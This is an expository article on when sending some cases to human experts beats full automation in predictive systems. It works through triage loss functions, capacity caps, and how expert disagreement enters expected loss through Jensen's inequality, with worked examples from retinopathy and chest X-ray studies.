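# When leaving some cases to people beats full automation, and how disagreement among experts changes the answer

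## Deferral, full automation and expected loss

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns an answer, such as whether a photograph of a retina shows disease, whether a message breaks a forum's rules, or how many days a patient will stay in hospital. An organisation with such a model has to decide how much of the work to give it. Under full automation, the model answers every case. In a hybrid arrangement, a rule sends some cases to a human expert, who answers them alone, and the model answers the rest. Computer scientists call sending cases to an expert "deferral", and study it under the names "learning to defer" and "algorithmic triage".

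Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that choosing between model and expert by comparing their average error treats automation as all or nothing. Their example was diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on roughly 4%, but dividing the photographs between them reduced the error to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from having more doctors look at each of the photographs left to them, so it would be smaller with a single doctor per deferred case.

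### The total loss of a divided workload

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) describes the problem with five symbols and a loss function. An instance x is the set of features the model receives for one case, such as the pixels of a photograph. The outcome y is the correct answer. x may not determine y. For example, two patients with identical records can stay in hospital for different lengths of time, so even an ideal model will sometimes be wrong. The model m turns x into a prediction m(x). Training selects m from a model class M, the set of predictors that a given design can represent, such as all straight lines or all settings of one neural network. The human prediction h is the answer of whichever expert receives the case. The triage policy π assigns each x a 0 if the model should predict and a 1 if a human should. The loss function scores a prediction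 against the outcome, with higher numbers for worse predictions.

The total loss of the arrangement is

L(π, m) = E[(1 − π(x)) · loss(m(x), y) + π(x) · loss(h, y)]

Since π(x) is either 0 or 1, exactly one of the two terms applies to any instance. If the model predicts, the factor 1 − π(x) equals 1 and the loss is that of the model's error; if a human predicts, the first term is zero, leaving only the loss from the expert's error. E is the expected value, the average over all the cases that might come in.

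Suppose a clinic leaves 80% of its photographs to the model, whose loss on them averages 0.02, and sends the other 20% to doctors, whose loss on them averages 0.20. The expected loss is then L = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056. Full automation is the policy π₀ that returns 0 for every instance. To calculate its expected loss, replace the 0.20 with the model's average loss on the photographs that had gone to doctors. Neither total depends on how well the doctors would have done on the 80% left to the model.

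The average is taken over x, y and h together, so it matters what h can depend on. Okati and colleagues describe h as a draw from a distribution that depends on x. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the same total loss in different notation, but let the expert's answer depend on both x and y. This allows for an expert who knows something about the outcome that x leaves out. For example, a doctor who has talked to the patient may say "disease" more often when there is disease, even among patients whose photographs look the same. Such private information is one of the main reasons to expect deferral to help.

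L measures prediction error and leaves out the expert's time. Okati and colleagues account for limited expert time by capping the share of cases that humans receive at b. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, instead add a known fee for each expert to that expert's loss. Raghu and colleagues also multiply the model's part of the sum by a factor λ to represent a planner who minds a machine's mistakes more than a doctor's. Any of these adjustments can reverse a comparison between deferral and full automation. If deferral lowers L by 0.01 but the expert's fee, averaged over all cases, is 0.02 in the same units, full automation is better.

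### An expert drawn at random

A deferred case goes to one person, and usually nobody knows in advance exactly how that person will answer. The distribution of h given x describes this uncertainty. Suppose ten doctors could receive a photograph, and seven would refer the patient to a specialist (coded 1) while three would not (coded 0). If the clinic assigns the photograph to one of the ten at random, h is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The mean human prediction μ_h is 0.7, although no doctor would give that answer. The expert variance Var(h|x), the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

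Okati and colleagues estimated this distribution in this way for 10,000 galaxy images, each of which at least 30 people had sorted into one of two types. They used the share of people who chose a type as its probability, and when the triage policy deferred an image, the simulation drew one answer according to those shares. They also treated the most common answer as the truth, so a person in this data can be wrong only by disagreeing with the majority. That assumption is convenient for an experiment but fits medicine poorly, because a majority of doctors can miss a disease.

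Variance here can mean several things. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises work by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that distinguishes three kinds of noise: level noise (some judges are harsher than others on average), pattern noise (people respond differently to particular cases) and occasion noise (the same radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days). The first two make experts differ from one another. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" for all unwanted variability in judgment. In the theory of deferral, it is more useful to reserve the word for variation unrelated to the outcome once x is known, since two doctors may disagree because one of them has noticed something.

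Var(h|x) is the sum of the spread between experts and each expert's own inconsistency. Suppose expert A, given one patient's file, is equally likely to predict a stay of 40 or 44 days, while expert B is equally likely to predict 50 or 54. Each expert's predictions have a variance of 4. The experts' averages, 42 and 52, have a variance of 25. The prediction of an expert chosen at random therefore has a variance of 29.

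A single expert can be very inconsistent. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier findings on pathologists who re-read breast biopsies six months after first reporting on them. They agreed with their own first reading 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (an early, contained form) and only 53% for benign tissue with atypical cells. For that last group, much of the variance would remain even if one trusted pathologist replaced a panel.

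Difficulty also varies from one instance to the next. Raghu and colleagues could pick out roughly 40% of the photographs on which their algorithm made no errors, while on a small set it did far worse than its average. This is variation across values of x, whereas Var(h|x) holds x fixed and lets the expert change. Uneven difficulty helps a triage policy choose which cases to defer, but disagreement on a given instance raises the expected squared loss of deferring it, by Jensen's inequality. In one simulation, Okati and colleagues gave their experts an error variance of 0.001 in one region of cases and 0.008 in another. The eightfold difference helps the policy decide where to send cases, but the variance of 0.008 increases the expected loss on cases sent to experts in that region.

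Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to measure the parts separately. They used 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and had reviewed the pooled judgments two months later. Counting any departure from the consensus as an error, they found a standard deviation of 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across rounds. These numbers are on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of an error), so they show relative size but can't go straight into a formula for Var(h|x), and the figure for annotators rests on only four people. When Chew and colleagues instead counted a label as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 across items and rose to 1.19 across annotators. The apparent split between item difficulty and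 differences among annotators therefore depends heavily on what counts as the right answer.

### Three ways to score an error

Take a patient who in fact stays 10 days, and a prediction of 7.

- Squared loss is (prediction − outcome)², here (7 − 10)² = 9.
- Absolute loss is |prediction − outcome|, here |7 − 10| = 3.
- 0–1 loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any other, here 1.

A prediction of 4 would be off by twice as much. Its absolute loss is 6, its squared loss is 36 (four times as high), and its 0–1 loss is still 1. Squared loss therefore penalizes rare large errors heavily. 0–1 loss is the same whatever the size of the error, and is the usual choice when the answer is a category such as "refer" or "do not refer".

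The expected loss of deferring a case also averages over the experts who might receive it. If seven of ten doctors give the right answer, the expected 0–1 loss of deferring is 0.3. Raghu and colleagues define human error on a photograph this way, as the share of individual doctors who disagree with the grade that a group of doctors settled on after discussion.

Whether the model or the expert has the lower expected loss can depend on the loss function. Suppose that on a certain kind of case the model is always off by 3 days, while the expert is exactly right half the time and off by 5 days otherwise. The expert has the lower expected loss under absolute error (2.5 versus 3), but the model does under squared error (9 versus 12.5).

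| Expected loss | Squared | Absolute | 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The expert should take these cases under absolute loss and 0–1 loss, but the model should keep them under squared loss. Only the loss differs between the columns, not how the expert or the model behaves, so a claim that humans "add value" to a model is incomplete unless it names the loss.

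### Abstention at a fixed price

Letting a machine decline to answer is much older than deferral. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the idea to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. In Chow's setting a classifier may reject a case, and each rejection costs a fixed amount c. The total loss becomes

E[(1 − π(x)) · loss(m(x), y) + π(x) · c]

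With two classes and 0–1 loss, a prediction made with confidence p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when 1 − p is below c, the loss for rejecting a case, and reject otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier needs to know only that the probability of a class exceeds 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that guessing at random between two classes has an expected loss of 0.5, so if c is higher than that, guessing is better than rejecting.

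The expression for abstention does not contain h. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forum whose moderation model learns to abstain on sarcastic messages because it tends to misread them. The decision to abstain does not depend on whether the moderators read sarcasm any better or whether they agree with one another.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer as the fix. They proved that abstention is the special case of deferral in which the human's loss is the same on every instance. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it. If the model errs on 25% of such cases, the doctor errs on 35%, and the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, Chow's rule passes the cases on because 0.25 is more than 0.2, and the error rate for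 these patients rises by ten percentage points. A fixed penalty is a reasonable simplification when the next step is a near-perfect laboratory test at a known cost. When the next step is a person, it ignores how that person's accuracy varies between cases, which determines whether deferring helps.

### Consultation

In deferral the expert's answer is final, while in consultation a person or program combines it with the model's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this difference can affect accuracy, using an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct. The model sees only the first fact, perhaps computed from vital signs, and the expert sees only the second, perhaps from the patient's spoken history. Each fact narrows four labels down to two, so the model and the expert are each right half the time. A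 triage policy can only choose which of them answers, so its accuracy can't exceed 1/2, whereas a predictor that receives both facts is always right.

Pugnana and colleagues write the combining predictor as g(x, h), where h can be the expert's answer or any other input from the expert. Deferral is the special case g(x, h) = h, in which the predictor repeats the expert's answer and ignores the model. The best possible consultation therefore can't have a higher expected loss than the best deferral, if asking costs the same in both. But an experiment in which a team of human and model beats the model alone may not be evidence for deferral, because the gain may come entirely from combining the expert's input with the model's.

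Some arrangements are hard to classify as either deferral or consultation. Punzi and colleagues describe human oversight, in which a person sees the model's prediction and accepts or overrules it. This is closer to consultation, because the person combines the prediction with their own judgment. Montreuil and colleagues study a system that picks both an expert and the extra information to buy for them, such as retrieved documents. The expert still decides alone, so this is deferral, though the system has some influence over how good h will be.

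### When the best arrangement includes deferral

The best fully automated system minimizes L(π₀, m) over all models m in M. The best hybrid minimizes L(π, m) over all models m in M and all triage policies π. Because π₀ is one of those policies, the hybrid's minimum loss can't be higher than that of full automation, provided that deferral carries no penalty and the policy is optimal. A policy learned from limited data carries no such guarantee. The remaining question is for which models, experts and losses the hybrid's minimum is strictly lower, so that minimizing L requires deferring some cases, and for which it requires no deferral.

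With the model held fixed, deferring some cases beats full automation exactly when the expert's expected loss is lower than the model's on a non-negligible share of instances. There may be many such instances even if the model has the lower average loss. A group of experts may provide none, even if the average of their answers is excellent, because each deferred case goes to only one of them.

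## Why a better average does not settle the matter

Suppose a model predicts better than human experts on average. On 90% of cases its expected loss is 0.02 and a human's is 0.05. The other 10% are harder for both, and there the model's expected loss is 0.30 and a human's is 0.15. Weighting each loss by its share of the cases gives three totals:

- Model alone: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048
- Humans alone: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.060
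- Hybrid, with humans taking the hard 10%: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.033

An organisation that compared only the model's total loss with the humans' would automate everything, and its loss would be about 45% higher than the hybrid's. The hard tenth of the cases accounts for 0.030 of the model's total loss of 0.048, and humans would halve the loss on those cases.

The gain depends on deferring the right cases. If the organisation deferred 10% of its cases at random, the total would be 0.9 × 0.048 + 0.1 × 0.060 = 0.0492, slightly worse than full automation. Deferring is better than automating by 0.15 for a hard case and worse by 0.03 for an easy one, so a triage policy breaks even when one in six of the cases it defers is hard. With random selection, only one in ten is hard. If one in five is hard, the policy beats full automation, even though four-fifths of its deferrals are mistakes.

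### A set of cases on which humans do better

Okati and colleagues give the general result as their Proposition 2. Take the model that performs best under full automation. If its expected loss is higher than the humans' on some set of instances with positive probability, then some policy that defers has a lower total loss than full automation, with the model unchanged.

To prove it, let π defer every instance in V and nothing else. Then

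L(π, m) = (model's loss outside V) + (humans' loss on V)

L(π₀, m) = (model's loss outside V) + (model's loss on V)

Each term in brackets is the average loss on a set multiplied by the probability of that set. The two lines differ only in their last term, which by assumption is smaller in the first line, so L(π, m) < L(π₀, m). In the example, V is the hard 10%, L(π, m) is 0.018 + 0.015 = 0.033, and L(π₀, m) is 0.018 + 0.030 = 0.048.

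V must have positive probability because a set with probability zero doesn't affect the average loss. For example, if x includes a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, any one exact value has probability zero, so being better at that value alone changes nothing. The proof doesn't require m to be the best automated model, so it also covers a model that an organisation has bought and can't retrain. Humans only have to be better on average across V, not on every instance in it. The proof still works if experts have private information, because the humans' loss on V averages over their answers and the outcomes together.

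The same reasoning applies when humans have the better average. In the simulation by Okati and colleagues, the outcomes followed one curve in some regions and a different curve in others, but the model could represent only one at a time. On its own, it had an average squared loss of 0.0053. The simulated experts gave the correct answer plus random noise, whose variance averages 0.00375 over the four regions, so giving them every case would have beaten full automation. Dividing the cases optimally between the model and the experts reduced the loss to 0.0020.

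### The best policy for a fixed model

Proposition 2 guarantees that a better policy exists but does not identify the best one. For that, define the human advantage on an instance as the model's expected loss minus the human's:

d(x) = E[loss(m(x), y) | x] − E[loss(h, y) | x]

The total loss from the previous section then becomes

L(π, m) = L(π₀, m) − E[π(x) · d(x)]

The hybrid's loss is the loss of full automation minus the advantage gained on the deferred cases. Only the last term depends on π. With no limit on deferrals, the loss is lowest when the policy defers every instance where d(x) is above zero and leaves the rest to the model. The equation also gives the converse of Proposition 2. If humans have an advantage only on a set of probability zero, the last term can't be positive, and no policy improves on full automation.

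Now suppose that humans can take at most a share b of the cases. A deferred case uses up a place that another case could have had, so a small positive advantage may no longer be enough. Theorem 3 of Okati and colleagues shows that the best policy is still a threshold: defer when d(x) > t, where t is the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimizes

τ · b + E[max(d(x) − τ, 0)]

This expression is a ceiling on what any permitted policy can gain. For any policy within the cap and any τ ≥ 0,

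E[π(x) · d(x)] = E[π(x) · (d(x) − τ)] + τ · E[π(x)] ≤ E[max(d(x) − τ, 0)] + τ · b

As the threshold τ increases, the ceiling changes at the rate b minus the share of instances with d(x) above τ, so it is lowest where that share equals b. A policy that defers exactly the instances with d(x) above this τ reaches the ceiling, so no other policy within the cap can do better. If humans have an advantage on a share of instances smaller than b, the ceiling is lowest at τ = 0 and some of the experts' capacity goes unused.

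In the 90/10 example, a cap raises the threshold if the human's loss varies across the hard cases. Suppose the model's loss is 0.30 on every hard case, while the human's is spread evenly from 0 to 0.30 and so still averages 0.15.

| Cap on deferrals | Threshold t | Share deferred | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 2% | 0.0426 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 5% | 0.0368 |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 0.0330 |
| 20% | 0 | 10% | 0.0330 |

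If experts can take at most 5% of cases, the model keeps half of the cases on which a human would do better. This loses only a quarter of the possible gain, because the experts take the cases where their advantage is largest. The threshold also equals the amount saved by letting experts take one more case, which is about 0.15 at the 5% cap. A planner can use this figure to decide whether hiring another expert is worth the salary.

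The strict inequality can defer too few cases when many have exactly the same advantage. In the original example, d(x) is 0.15 on every hard case, so a cap of 5% sets t at 0.15. No case exceeds that threshold, and the rule as written defers nothing. The policy has to select half of the tied cases some other way, for instance at random, which gives a total loss of 0.0405.

A fee per deferral has a similar effect to a cap. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a fixed classifier and a fee c for each call to the expert, under which a case is deferred when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. In the table, a fee of 0.15 would select the same cases as a cap of 5%. Their effects differ when the mix of cases changes. If a clinic suddenly receives a larger share of difficult photographs, a fee leaves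 the threshold unchanged and the doctors' workload grows. A cap keeps the workload the same but raises the threshold, so the model decides more of the cases that a doctor would have handled better.

Under either rule, the model should keep an uncertain case if the human would do worse, as in the melanoma example. A human should also take a case the model is fairly sure of if the human's expected loss is lower, for example 0.02 compared with the model's 0.10.

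### Disagreement is already in the human term

The human part of d(x), E[loss(h, y) | x], averages over the experts who might receive the case, so it already includes their disagreement. If six of ten doctors would grade a photograph correctly, deferring it to one of them has an expected 0–1 loss of 0.4. A planner who entered a human loss of 0 because a majority vote of the ten would be right would overstate the human advantage by 0.4. Measuring the 0.4 correctly and then subtracting a further penalty because the doctors disagree would count the disagreement twice.

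The simulation by Okati and colleagues is an extreme case because its experts have no systematic error, so their squared loss comes entirely from variance. Averaging the predictions of a large panel would have brought that loss close to zero. The policy compared the model with a single expert's prediction, and deferral still reduced the loss because the model's loss was higher than the expert variance in some regions. The 0.15 in the 90/10 example should likewise be read as the average loss of individual experts, including their disagreement.

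### The retinopathy study of 2019

Raghu and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs of the retina graded from 1 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 5 (the most advanced form). The task was to decide whether the patient needed a specialist, which a grade of 3 or higher indicates. They trained a neural network on a large collection in which most photographs had between one and three grades, and evaluated it on a smaller collection in which many doctors had independently graded every photograph. They used the adjudicated grade, which doctors had agreed on in discussion, as the truth.

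To compare the doctors and the network on individual photographs, the researchers needed an error probability for each. The doctors' came directly from their individual grades. The network gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1, but such scores often don't match the real chance of error. So the researchers drew one doctor's grade at random for every photograph, counted the referrals, and had the network refer the same number of photographs, starting with its highest scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the network's error probability on each photograph to be how often its decision contradicted the adjudicated grade. This method mainly captures uncertainty about where to put the cut-off, so a photograph with a confident but wrong score gets an error probability near 1.

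Doctors were less likely than the network to make an error on about 5% of the photographs. Triage reduced the error rate from 4% under full automation to 3.5%. If that whole drop came from deferring only those 5%, each to one doctor, the doctors' error rate on them would have to be ten percentage points lower than the network's on average.

However, each deferred photograph went to more than one doctor, because the study kept the total number of doctors' grades fixed and reassigned the grades saved by automation to the remaining photographs. If the total allowed one grade per photograph and the network handled three-quarters of them, each of the rest received four grades, which the researchers combined by majority vote. Part of the half-point difference therefore comes from the extra opinions.

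Raghu and colleagues trained two smaller networks to choose the cases. One predicted whether the main network's grade would differ from the doctors' grades. The other predicted whether the grades from two halves of the group of doctors would differ, as a stand-in for human error. This proxy is reasonable because when doctors disagree, at least one of them is wrong. It fails when they agree on the wrong answer, because the predicted human error is then low while the real error is high.

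The researchers also ranked the photographs by the true difference in error probabilities, which is impossible in practice because it requires the adjudicated grade. This ideal triage performed considerably better than the predicted version, though the gap is probably somewhat overstated because the same grades were used to rank the photographs and to score the result. The researchers concluded that better predictions of who will err might improve results more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy. Even a crude rule, deferring the photographs on which the network's score was closest to 0.5, beat both full automation and doctors alone.

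A second collection had no adjudicated grades, so the researchers used half of each photograph's grades to define the truth and the other half to represent the doctors. Doctors did better on about 10% of these photographs, and triage again beat both alternatives.

### Newer studies

*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart. It used 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul, each read by three retina specialists, and commercial software from VUNO, a company that employs two of the study's four authors. The study simulated a workflow in which the software closed the case if it found no disease, and one specialist read the photograph and decided if it did. The simulation used readings that the specialists had already made without seeing the software's output. Because only one specialist decided each deferred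 case, unlike in the 2019 study, the results include no benefit from extra opinions.

For diabetic retinopathy, specialists had to read only 7.3% to 8.0% of the photographs, but sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes detected, fell to 0.884, from 0.917 when specialists read everything. Some fall was almost inevitable because a photograph counts as diseased only if both the software and the specialist classify it that way. This can remove a specialist's false alarms but can never find a case the specialist would have missed. Overall accuracy rose slightly for two specialists and fell slightly for the third.

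Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Based on the rates reported for the most experienced specialist, the arrangement removed 21 false alarms but added 15 missed cases. That is a net gain of six correct answers, so the arrangement is better if both errors count equally (0–1 loss). It is worse if a missed case is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and most screening programmes would weight a miss far more heavily than that. A more cautious setting of the software recovered much of the lost sensitivity and raised the specialists' share of the photographs by only about one percentage point.

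The main comparison in that study is with specialists reading everything. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same photographs and software, gives figures for full automation, measured against a different, adjudicated standard. Alone, the software missed 37 of 538 diseased eyes and raised 72 false alarms among 6,857 photographs. Its errors were concentrated in the photographs it called diseased, where it was wrong on 72 of 573 (12.6%), compared with 37 of the 6,284 it called healthy (0.6%). This resembles the 90/10 example and explains why deferring only the positive calls is a sensible crude rule. Specialists can then correct the 72 false alarms, though they never see the 37 missed cases.

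The result also depends on which specialist receives the case. For age-related macular degeneration, another retinal disease, the three specialists detected between 65% and 99% of diseased eyes when reading alone. Using the software to screen out negatives raised one specialist's accuracy from 92.6% to 96.1% and left another's almost unchanged at about 95%. Park and colleagues also excluded the 6% to 12% of photographs for this disease on which the two specialists who supplied the reference answer disagreed. Experts are likely to disagree most about those photographs, so both arrangements probably look more accurate than they would in a clinic.

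None of this required an estimate of the human advantage d(x), because the policy used only the software's answer. Attempts to learn when to defer have had mixed results. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned policies with five simple rules that defer when the model is uncertain. They used about 101,000 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. As a good policy defers more cases, the model should become more accurate on the rest. Both learned policies achieved this at first, but one deteriorated once it deferred more than about 15% of cases and the other beyond about 40%. One had learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, whether or not the model was likely to get them wrong. Three of the five uncertainty rules kept improving as they deferred more. The experiment had no human readers, so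 it tested only whether a policy can find the model's errors, which is half of what the threshold rule requires.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used human readings of 324 chest X-rays, each read by up to ten radiologists. The model's accuracy was 92.0% and the radiologists' was 91.9%. A learned policy for dividing the cases between them also reached 92.0%, so it did no better than full automation. When the policy could also send a case to a radiologist who saw the model's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. Because that option is a form of consultation, the improvement is not evidence for deferral alone. Ordinary deferral did beat both the model and the humans on two larger collections. On one of them it reached 95.0%, compared with 91.0% for the model and 90.2% for the humans. But the researchers had simulated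 the model for those collections by flipping correct answers at a fixed rate for each disease, which may have made its errors easier to predict than those of a real model.

Sun and colleagues attribute the tie on the real readings to the small number of X-rays. They also had to pool the radiologists' answers into one composite expert because different radiologists had read different images. The 91.9% is therefore the accuracy of the pooled answer, but a deferred X-ray would go to one radiologist, whose expected accuracy could be lower.

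## What Jensen's inequality shows about disagreeing experts

A pooled answer can be much more accurate than the people who contributed to it, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how well one of them would handle a case alone. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of this difference for many loss functions, and under squared loss a short calculation also gives its size.

The inequality concerns convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with the bowl-shaped graph of z². For any convex function f and any quantity z that varies at random,

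E[f(z)] ≥ f(E[z])

Suppose z is 0 half the time and 10 half the time. The square of its average is 5², or 25, while the average of its squares, 0 and 100, is 50. If f is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches, the two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal only when z never varies.

For a deferred case, z is the answer of whichever expert receives it, and f(z) is the loss from that answer once the outcome is known. The left side is then the organisation's expected loss if it sends the case to one expert chosen at random, and the right side is the loss from the experts' mean answer.

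### Three experts and a model

Suppose three experts estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Their answers are 2, 4 and 9, and the patient stays 5 days. The mean answer is 5, so its squared loss is 0. The experts' squared losses are 9, 1 and 16. If the hospital picks one answer at random, the expected loss is 26/3, or about 8.67. This equals the variance of the answers because their mean happens to equal the actual stay.

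Now suppose a model predicts 7 days, for a loss of 4. The model should keep the case, because a randomly drawn expert has an expected loss of 8.67. A planner who instead compared the model's loss with the 0 loss of the experts' mean answer would wrongly defer the case. The expert who answered 4 days would have beaten the model, but a random draw picks that expert only one time in three.

| Model's prediction | Model's squared loss | Choice based on the experts' mean | Correct choice |
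|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Defer | Automate |
| 7 | 4 | Defer | Automate |
| 8 | 9 | Defer | Defer |
| 9 | 16 | Defer | Defer |

Deferring to a randomly chosen expert gives a lower expected loss only once the model is wrong by almost three days. Even then, the experts' disagreement makes the gain smaller than a calculation from their mean would give. When the model predicts 9 days, deferring the case lowers the expected loss by 7.33, rather than the 16 calculated from the mean.

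The gap between the mean and a random expert would have been the same for any outcome. To see why, split an expert's error into two parts, h − y = (h − μ_h) + (μ_h − y). Squaring this and averaging over the experts gives

E[(h − y)²] = (μ_h − y)² + Var(h)

The cross term, 2(μ_h − y) · E[h − μ_h], is zero because the experts' deviations from their mean cancel out. If the patient had stayed 10 days, the mean's loss would have been 25 and a random expert's expected loss would have been 33.67, again 8.67 more.

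Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in 1994 for ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions a program combines. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. It holds only for squared loss, and only if the program takes the ordinary average of the predictions.

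### Proposition 1 and its premises

Okati and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole workload in their Proposition 1. Take the total loss L(π, m) and replace each human prediction h with the mean human prediction μ_h for that instance. According to the proposition, the result is too low:

E[(1 − π(x)) · loss(m(x), y) + π(x) · loss(μ_h, y)] < L(π, m)

The proof applies Jensen's inequality to each deferred instance and then averages over instances. The model's part is the same on both sides of the inequality, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The proof depends on assumptions about the experts, the loss and the outcome.

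The inequality is strict only if the experts disagree and the policy defers a non-negligible share of the instances on which they disagree. If the experts always agree, h equals μ_h and the strict inequality fails. It also fails under full automation, because the human term is zero on both sides, and under a policy that defers only cases on which the experts are unanimous.

The loss has to be strictly convex in the prediction. Squared loss meets this condition, but several other common losses do not.

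The premise about the outcome is that h and y are independent given x, so someone who already knows x learns nothing about the expert's answer from being told the outcome. This lets the proof hold y fixed while averaging over the answers that experts give for x. The premise usually holds in machine learning theory, where this kind of calculation is standard. The variation there comes from the choice of training data, and a model trained on other patients' records has no information about this patient beyond x. A doctor who has examined the patient may know more, and then the gap can be smaller than the variance or even change sign.

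If h and y are independent given x, the understatement under squared loss is exactly

E[π(x) · Var(h|x)]

The variance penalty is the amount by which a hybrid's true loss exceeds the loss calculated from mean answers. Suppose a hospital defers 20% of its patients to experts, whose predictions for each deferred patient have a variance of 29, as in the earlier example of experts A and B. The penalty is then 0.2 × 29 = 5.8 per patient, averaged over all patients.

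The same calculation gives a simple rule for a single instance. Write ȳ for the average outcome among cases with the same x. The two expected losses are

H: (μ_h − ȳ)² + Var(h|x) + Var(y|x)

Model: (m(x) − ȳ)² + Var(y|x)

The last term is the part of the outcome that x can't predict. It is the same for both and cancels, so a human should take the case when

(μ_h − ȳ)² + Var(h|x) < (m(x) − ȳ)²

Once trained, the model normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same x, so it has no variance term. Any model whose prediction is within one standard deviation of ȳ is therefore more accurate than experts whose mean is perfect. If the experts' variance is 29, the model can be off by 5.3 days and still be the better choice.

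### What a planner gets wrong by using the mean

A planner who scores experts by their mean prediction calculates a human advantage of d(x) + Var(h|x), when the true advantage is d(x). If experts have unlimited time, this error can only lead the planner to defer too many cases. The planner wrongly defers those where the model is better than a random expert by less than the variance.

When expert time is limited, the planner can also defer the wrong cases to experts. Suppose half the cases are type A and half are type B, and experts can take half the workload.

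| Squared loss | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 6 |
| Experts' mean answer | 1 | 1 |
| Expert variance | 8 | 1 |
| Random expert | 9 | 2 |
| Apparent human advantage | 9 | 5 |
| True human advantage | 1 | 4 |

Using the mean, the planner defers type A and expects a total loss of 3.5. The actual total is 7.5, only slightly below the 8 from full automation. Deferring type B would have reduced it to 6. The model and individual experts both perform worst on type A, but the experts' errors cancel in the mean, so it doesn't reflect how difficult type A is for each of them.

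The planner can avoid this mistake by scoring each expert's answer separately and then averaging the losses. Organisations that keep only a consensus label for each case can't do this.

### Why disagreement can look like an argument for deferral

Jensen's inequality counts against deferral. For a given mean answer, more disagreement means a higher expected loss for each deferred case. The opposite conclusion, that a hybrid is better because experts disagree, can arise from running Proposition 1 together with Proposition 2, which guarantees that some hybrid beats full automation if humans have a lower expected loss on some set of cases. When the premises of both hold, there is a policy π for which

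(loss calculated with μ_h) < L(π, m) < L(π₀, m)

Disagreement produces the inequality on the left, which compares a hybrid with an idealised version of itself and doesn't involve full automation. The inequality on the right favours the hybrid, but it holds just as well for experts who always agree, so it doesn't follow from the two that disagreement favours the hybrid. Disagreement affects the right inequality only by raising the human loss, which makes its premise harder to satisfy.

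The three experts' answers are a counterexample to the combined reading. With the model at 7 days, Proposition 1 holds because 0 is less than 8.67, but deferral loses because 8.67 is more than 4. If the experts had all answered 5, removing the disagreement but keeping the same mean, Proposition 1 would not have applied and deferral would have won by 4.

Ensemble learning is another likely source of the confusion, because disagreement has a good reputation there. For squared loss and several others, Wood and colleagues prove that

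expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias here is the systematic part of each member's error, variance is how much a member's predictions change with its training data, and diversity is the disagreement among members. The minus sign means that, for a given bias and variance, more disagreement lowers the loss of the combined prediction. An organisation gets this benefit only if it collects several answers and combines them. With a single member, diversity is zero and only that member's bias and variance remain.

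Even for an ensemble, more disagreement is not in itself an improvement. Experts who answered 0, 3 and 12 would be more diverse than those who answered 2, 4 and 9, but their mean would still be 5, so the panel's combined answer would be no better. The expected loss of a randomly chosen member would rise from 8.67 to 26. Wood and colleagues likewise argue against maximising diversity, because changes that increase it can also increase the members' individual errors.

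If anything, Proposition 1 favors automation, because a program that could reproduce μ_h from x alone would achieve the lower loss without asking any experts.

### Absolute loss and other convex losses

In the first two public versions of their paper, Okati and colleagues claimed Proposition 1 for any convex loss. They restricted it to squared loss in the final version. Some restriction was necessary, because a convex loss can have straight stretches, where the strict inequality can fail.

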